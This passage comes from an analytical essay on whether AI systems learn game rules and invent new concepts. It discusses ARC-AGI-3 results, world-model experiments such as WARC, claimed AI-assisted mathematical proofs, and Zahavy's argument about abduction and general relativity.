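| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

### What near-perfect play shows

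Astra's efficiency is stronger evidence than its success. In the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. The designers check that random play doesn't complete any level after the first, even in a million steps. An agent that beats people on so many unfamiliar levels must somehow be working out what its actions will do.

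That doesn't make Astra as efficient as a person in Chollet's sense, because the score doesn't account for what a model learned before it saw the game. A company could generate millions of similar games and train on them. ARC-AGI-3's designers think something like this happened with their earlier puzzles, either by accident or on purpose. Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour code in its reasoning although the prompt never mentioned it. The designers tried to make the private games unlike the public ones, which reduces this risk, but outsiders can't check what Astra trained on. Astra's thinking is also expensive, at about $340 per game in its best run, while the foundation paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus small bonuses.

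Astra kept some of its information about a game in its notes. One note reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which represents the game's state in text. Others listed which control performed which operation, or set out a plan. ARC Prize calls such notes compact symbolic world models. That seems a fair description, but ARC Prize reports no intervention on the notes. An experimenter could change one rule in them and see whether Astra's next moves followed the false rule. This would be much easier than editing activations and wouldn't require access to the weights.

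In a separate test, Astra could also write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols moved. It wrote another program to compare predictions with what happened. This code is a world model in the full sense, and the agent could use it to try out any plan. But the code is stored in files, and an ordinary program does the searching. The transformer still had to work out the rules to write the code, but it didn't have to hold all the rules in its activations or simulate long sequences of moves internally.

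Other developers have built systems around this division of labour. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists one called Tycho, which can have a separate builder produce a runnable world model and test it against the evidence. Tycho's developers report 100 per cent on the public games. Strands Agents, which makes software for AI agents, claims 99.95 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in its own harness, while the model's official score is 30.16 per cent. Scores on the public games are weak evidence because developers can study those games in advance. ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100 per cent on them by replaying human moves.

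### Finding the rules, predicting and reaching the goal

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40 per cent on the official ARC-AGI-3 games in March, but in *DiG-bench* (2026) it completed every level of five text games that imitate the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games. The coloured grids may therefore have caused part of its difficulty. ARC-AGI-3's designers deny that reading the grids holds models back. They point out that Claude Opus 4.6's score on a version of one game rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent when it used a harness from Duke University. But that harness let the model run code on its record of the game, which may also have made the grids easier to read. With the same harness, the model still scored zero on another game.

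In one DiG-bench game, Gemini beat seven of the eight levels when it was given the rules but only two when it had to discover them, so discovering the rules seems to have been the main obstacle there.

Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* that a game score mixes learning the rules with exploring and planning, so it normally can't separate these abilities. To separate them, AutumnBench, a 2025 benchmark based on the WorldTest framework, lets an agent explore a small world without any reward, then tests it on prediction, planning and detecting changes in the rules. An agent that has learned how its world works but can't plan should do well on the prediction tests and badly on the planning tests, whereas on ARC-AGI-3 it would just get a low score.

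Onoda and colleagues measured only rule learning. They identified 69 recurring rules in 20 ARC-AGI-3 games. In one example, a certain tile rotates a piece when the player steps on it. Each time a rule operates counts as one exposure. They scored predictions only on the cells the rule changes, because a model that copied the previous grid would get 98.8 per cent of all cells right. A rule counted as learned once accuracy reached 80 per cent and stayed there.

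WARC is a small transformer with 35 million weights that predicts the next grid from the last three grids and actions. It first trained on recordings of people playing other games. In a new game, it adjusted its weights after every move. WARC learned about four-fifths of the rules, half of them within about 80 exposures. Without the adjustments, it learned only one in seven. After 10 to 19 exposures, it could also predict the effects of keys in new places with about 80 per cent accuracy, so it wasn't just memorising. But its rules were sometimes too simple. Once it had learned how an object moved, it tended to predict that the object would pass through the first wall it met.

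People seem to learn much faster than this. They need fewer than five actions for the first level of one game and about 50 for the sixth, too few for 80 exposures to each rule. Astra usually needs even fewer actions than people. WARC takes in only three grids at a time, so it can store anything older only in its weights, whereas Astra can reread its notes and earlier reasoning. WARC's results therefore don't show that a large language model has to change its weights to learn a game.

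The researchers also tested how much an agent's play improves with good predictions. They used a simple exploration program that favours actions with novel results. On its own, it scored 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 100. WARC's predictions raised the score to 0.46, and perfect predictions from the game's own code raised it only to 1.39. The program did not try to work out the goal, so even perfect predictions helped it little.

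### Does a new proof need a new concept?

These games have new rules but involve familiar things such as tiles, keys and walls. Open problems in mathematics may demand more, and their solutions can't be in the training data if nobody has found them. OpenAI says that Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture holds that in any network where removing a single link never cuts off one part from another, one can choose a set of loops that together use each link exactly twice. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many had proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors.

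Faisal reports even larger claims: a proof by OpenAI about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge working with Claude. The second would be one of the most important results in mathematics, and a short news article is not enough reason to accept it. When a person and a model work together, it is also hard to tell which had the decisive idea.

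Even if all these proofs are right, they may only combine known concepts in ways that specialists had missed. A conjecture's terms are already defined, so a model can settle it without inventing new concepts. Counting new definitions wouldn't help much to identify invention, because most long proofs introduce some for convenience. A better sign is whether a definition proves useful elsewhere. Évariste Galois used groups to study which polynomial equations can be solved using only arithmetic and roots, and mathematicians later found groups useful in geometry, physics and many other fields.

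This suggests a rough measure. If a definition takes d lines to state and shortens each of n proofs by s lines, the total saving is

ns − d

A concept like that of a group shortens proofs far more than a definition made for a single proof, which saves little or nothing. ARC-AGI-3's designers use a similar idea to decide whether two games are different enough. If one program can solve both and is at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate programs combined, the games are probably too alike. Researchers could search the Lean proofs for definitions that are absent from earlier mathematics and that shorten several proofs. Neither OpenAI's account of Sol nor Faisal's article names such a concept. For now, the results are better evidence that models can combine existing concepts with great skill than that they can invent new ones.

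### Could a language model have invented general relativity?

Zahavy (2026), of Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models are structurally unable to invent the premises of a new theory. He grants that they are good at finding patterns in data and increasingly good at deducing consequences from premises. But in his main example, Einstein's theory of gravity, almost no data called for a new theory. Newton's laws were extremely accurate, and astronomers attributed the one known anomaly, in Mercury's orbit, to an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no errors to reduce. Einstein also couldn't have deduced his premises, because deduction starts from premises.

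Zahavy thinks Einstein got the starting ideas for general relativity by imagining physical experiences. Someone falling from a roof would feel no gravity, and someone in an accelerating rocket would see dropped objects fall as they do on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same. Zahavy calls this step abduction, which means inventing a hypothesis to explain something surprising. He holds that language models lack the sensory grounding for it, and suggests giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can intervene.

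The games count against the broadest version of Zahavy's claim. He says that the earlier ARC puzzles require abduction, because they give too few examples for statistics and no rules for deduction. ARC-AGI-3 also makes players look for their own evidence, and systems built on language models now play it almost perfectly. In the maze game, Astra built a simulation to test its ideas. Still, the right guess in these games is never as strange as curved space and time, and a player who guesses wrongly finds out within a few moves, while Einstein had to wait years for the crucial observations of starlight.

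Zahavy's point about errors is also weaker than it looks. Training needs errors to adjust the weights, but a trained model can notice a problem while it reasons, without changing its weights. A conflict between two theories motivated Einstein, and Zahavy accepts that a model could find such a conflict in the scientific literature. His remaining claim, that only imagined sensation could have supplied the solution, rests mainly on Einstein's account of his own thinking, and one physicist's account can't show that there is no other way.

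The mathematical proofs don't refute Zahavy, because a model that proves a conjecture starts from axioms that people chose. He also limits his proposal to the physical sciences and says that mathematics would need a different kind of simulation. A more direct test would be to train a model only on texts written before 1907 and see whether it proposed that gravity and acceleration are equivalent. There may be too little text from that period to train a capable model, and all later text would have to be excluded. ARC Prize may offer a more practical test. According to Faisal, it plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones.
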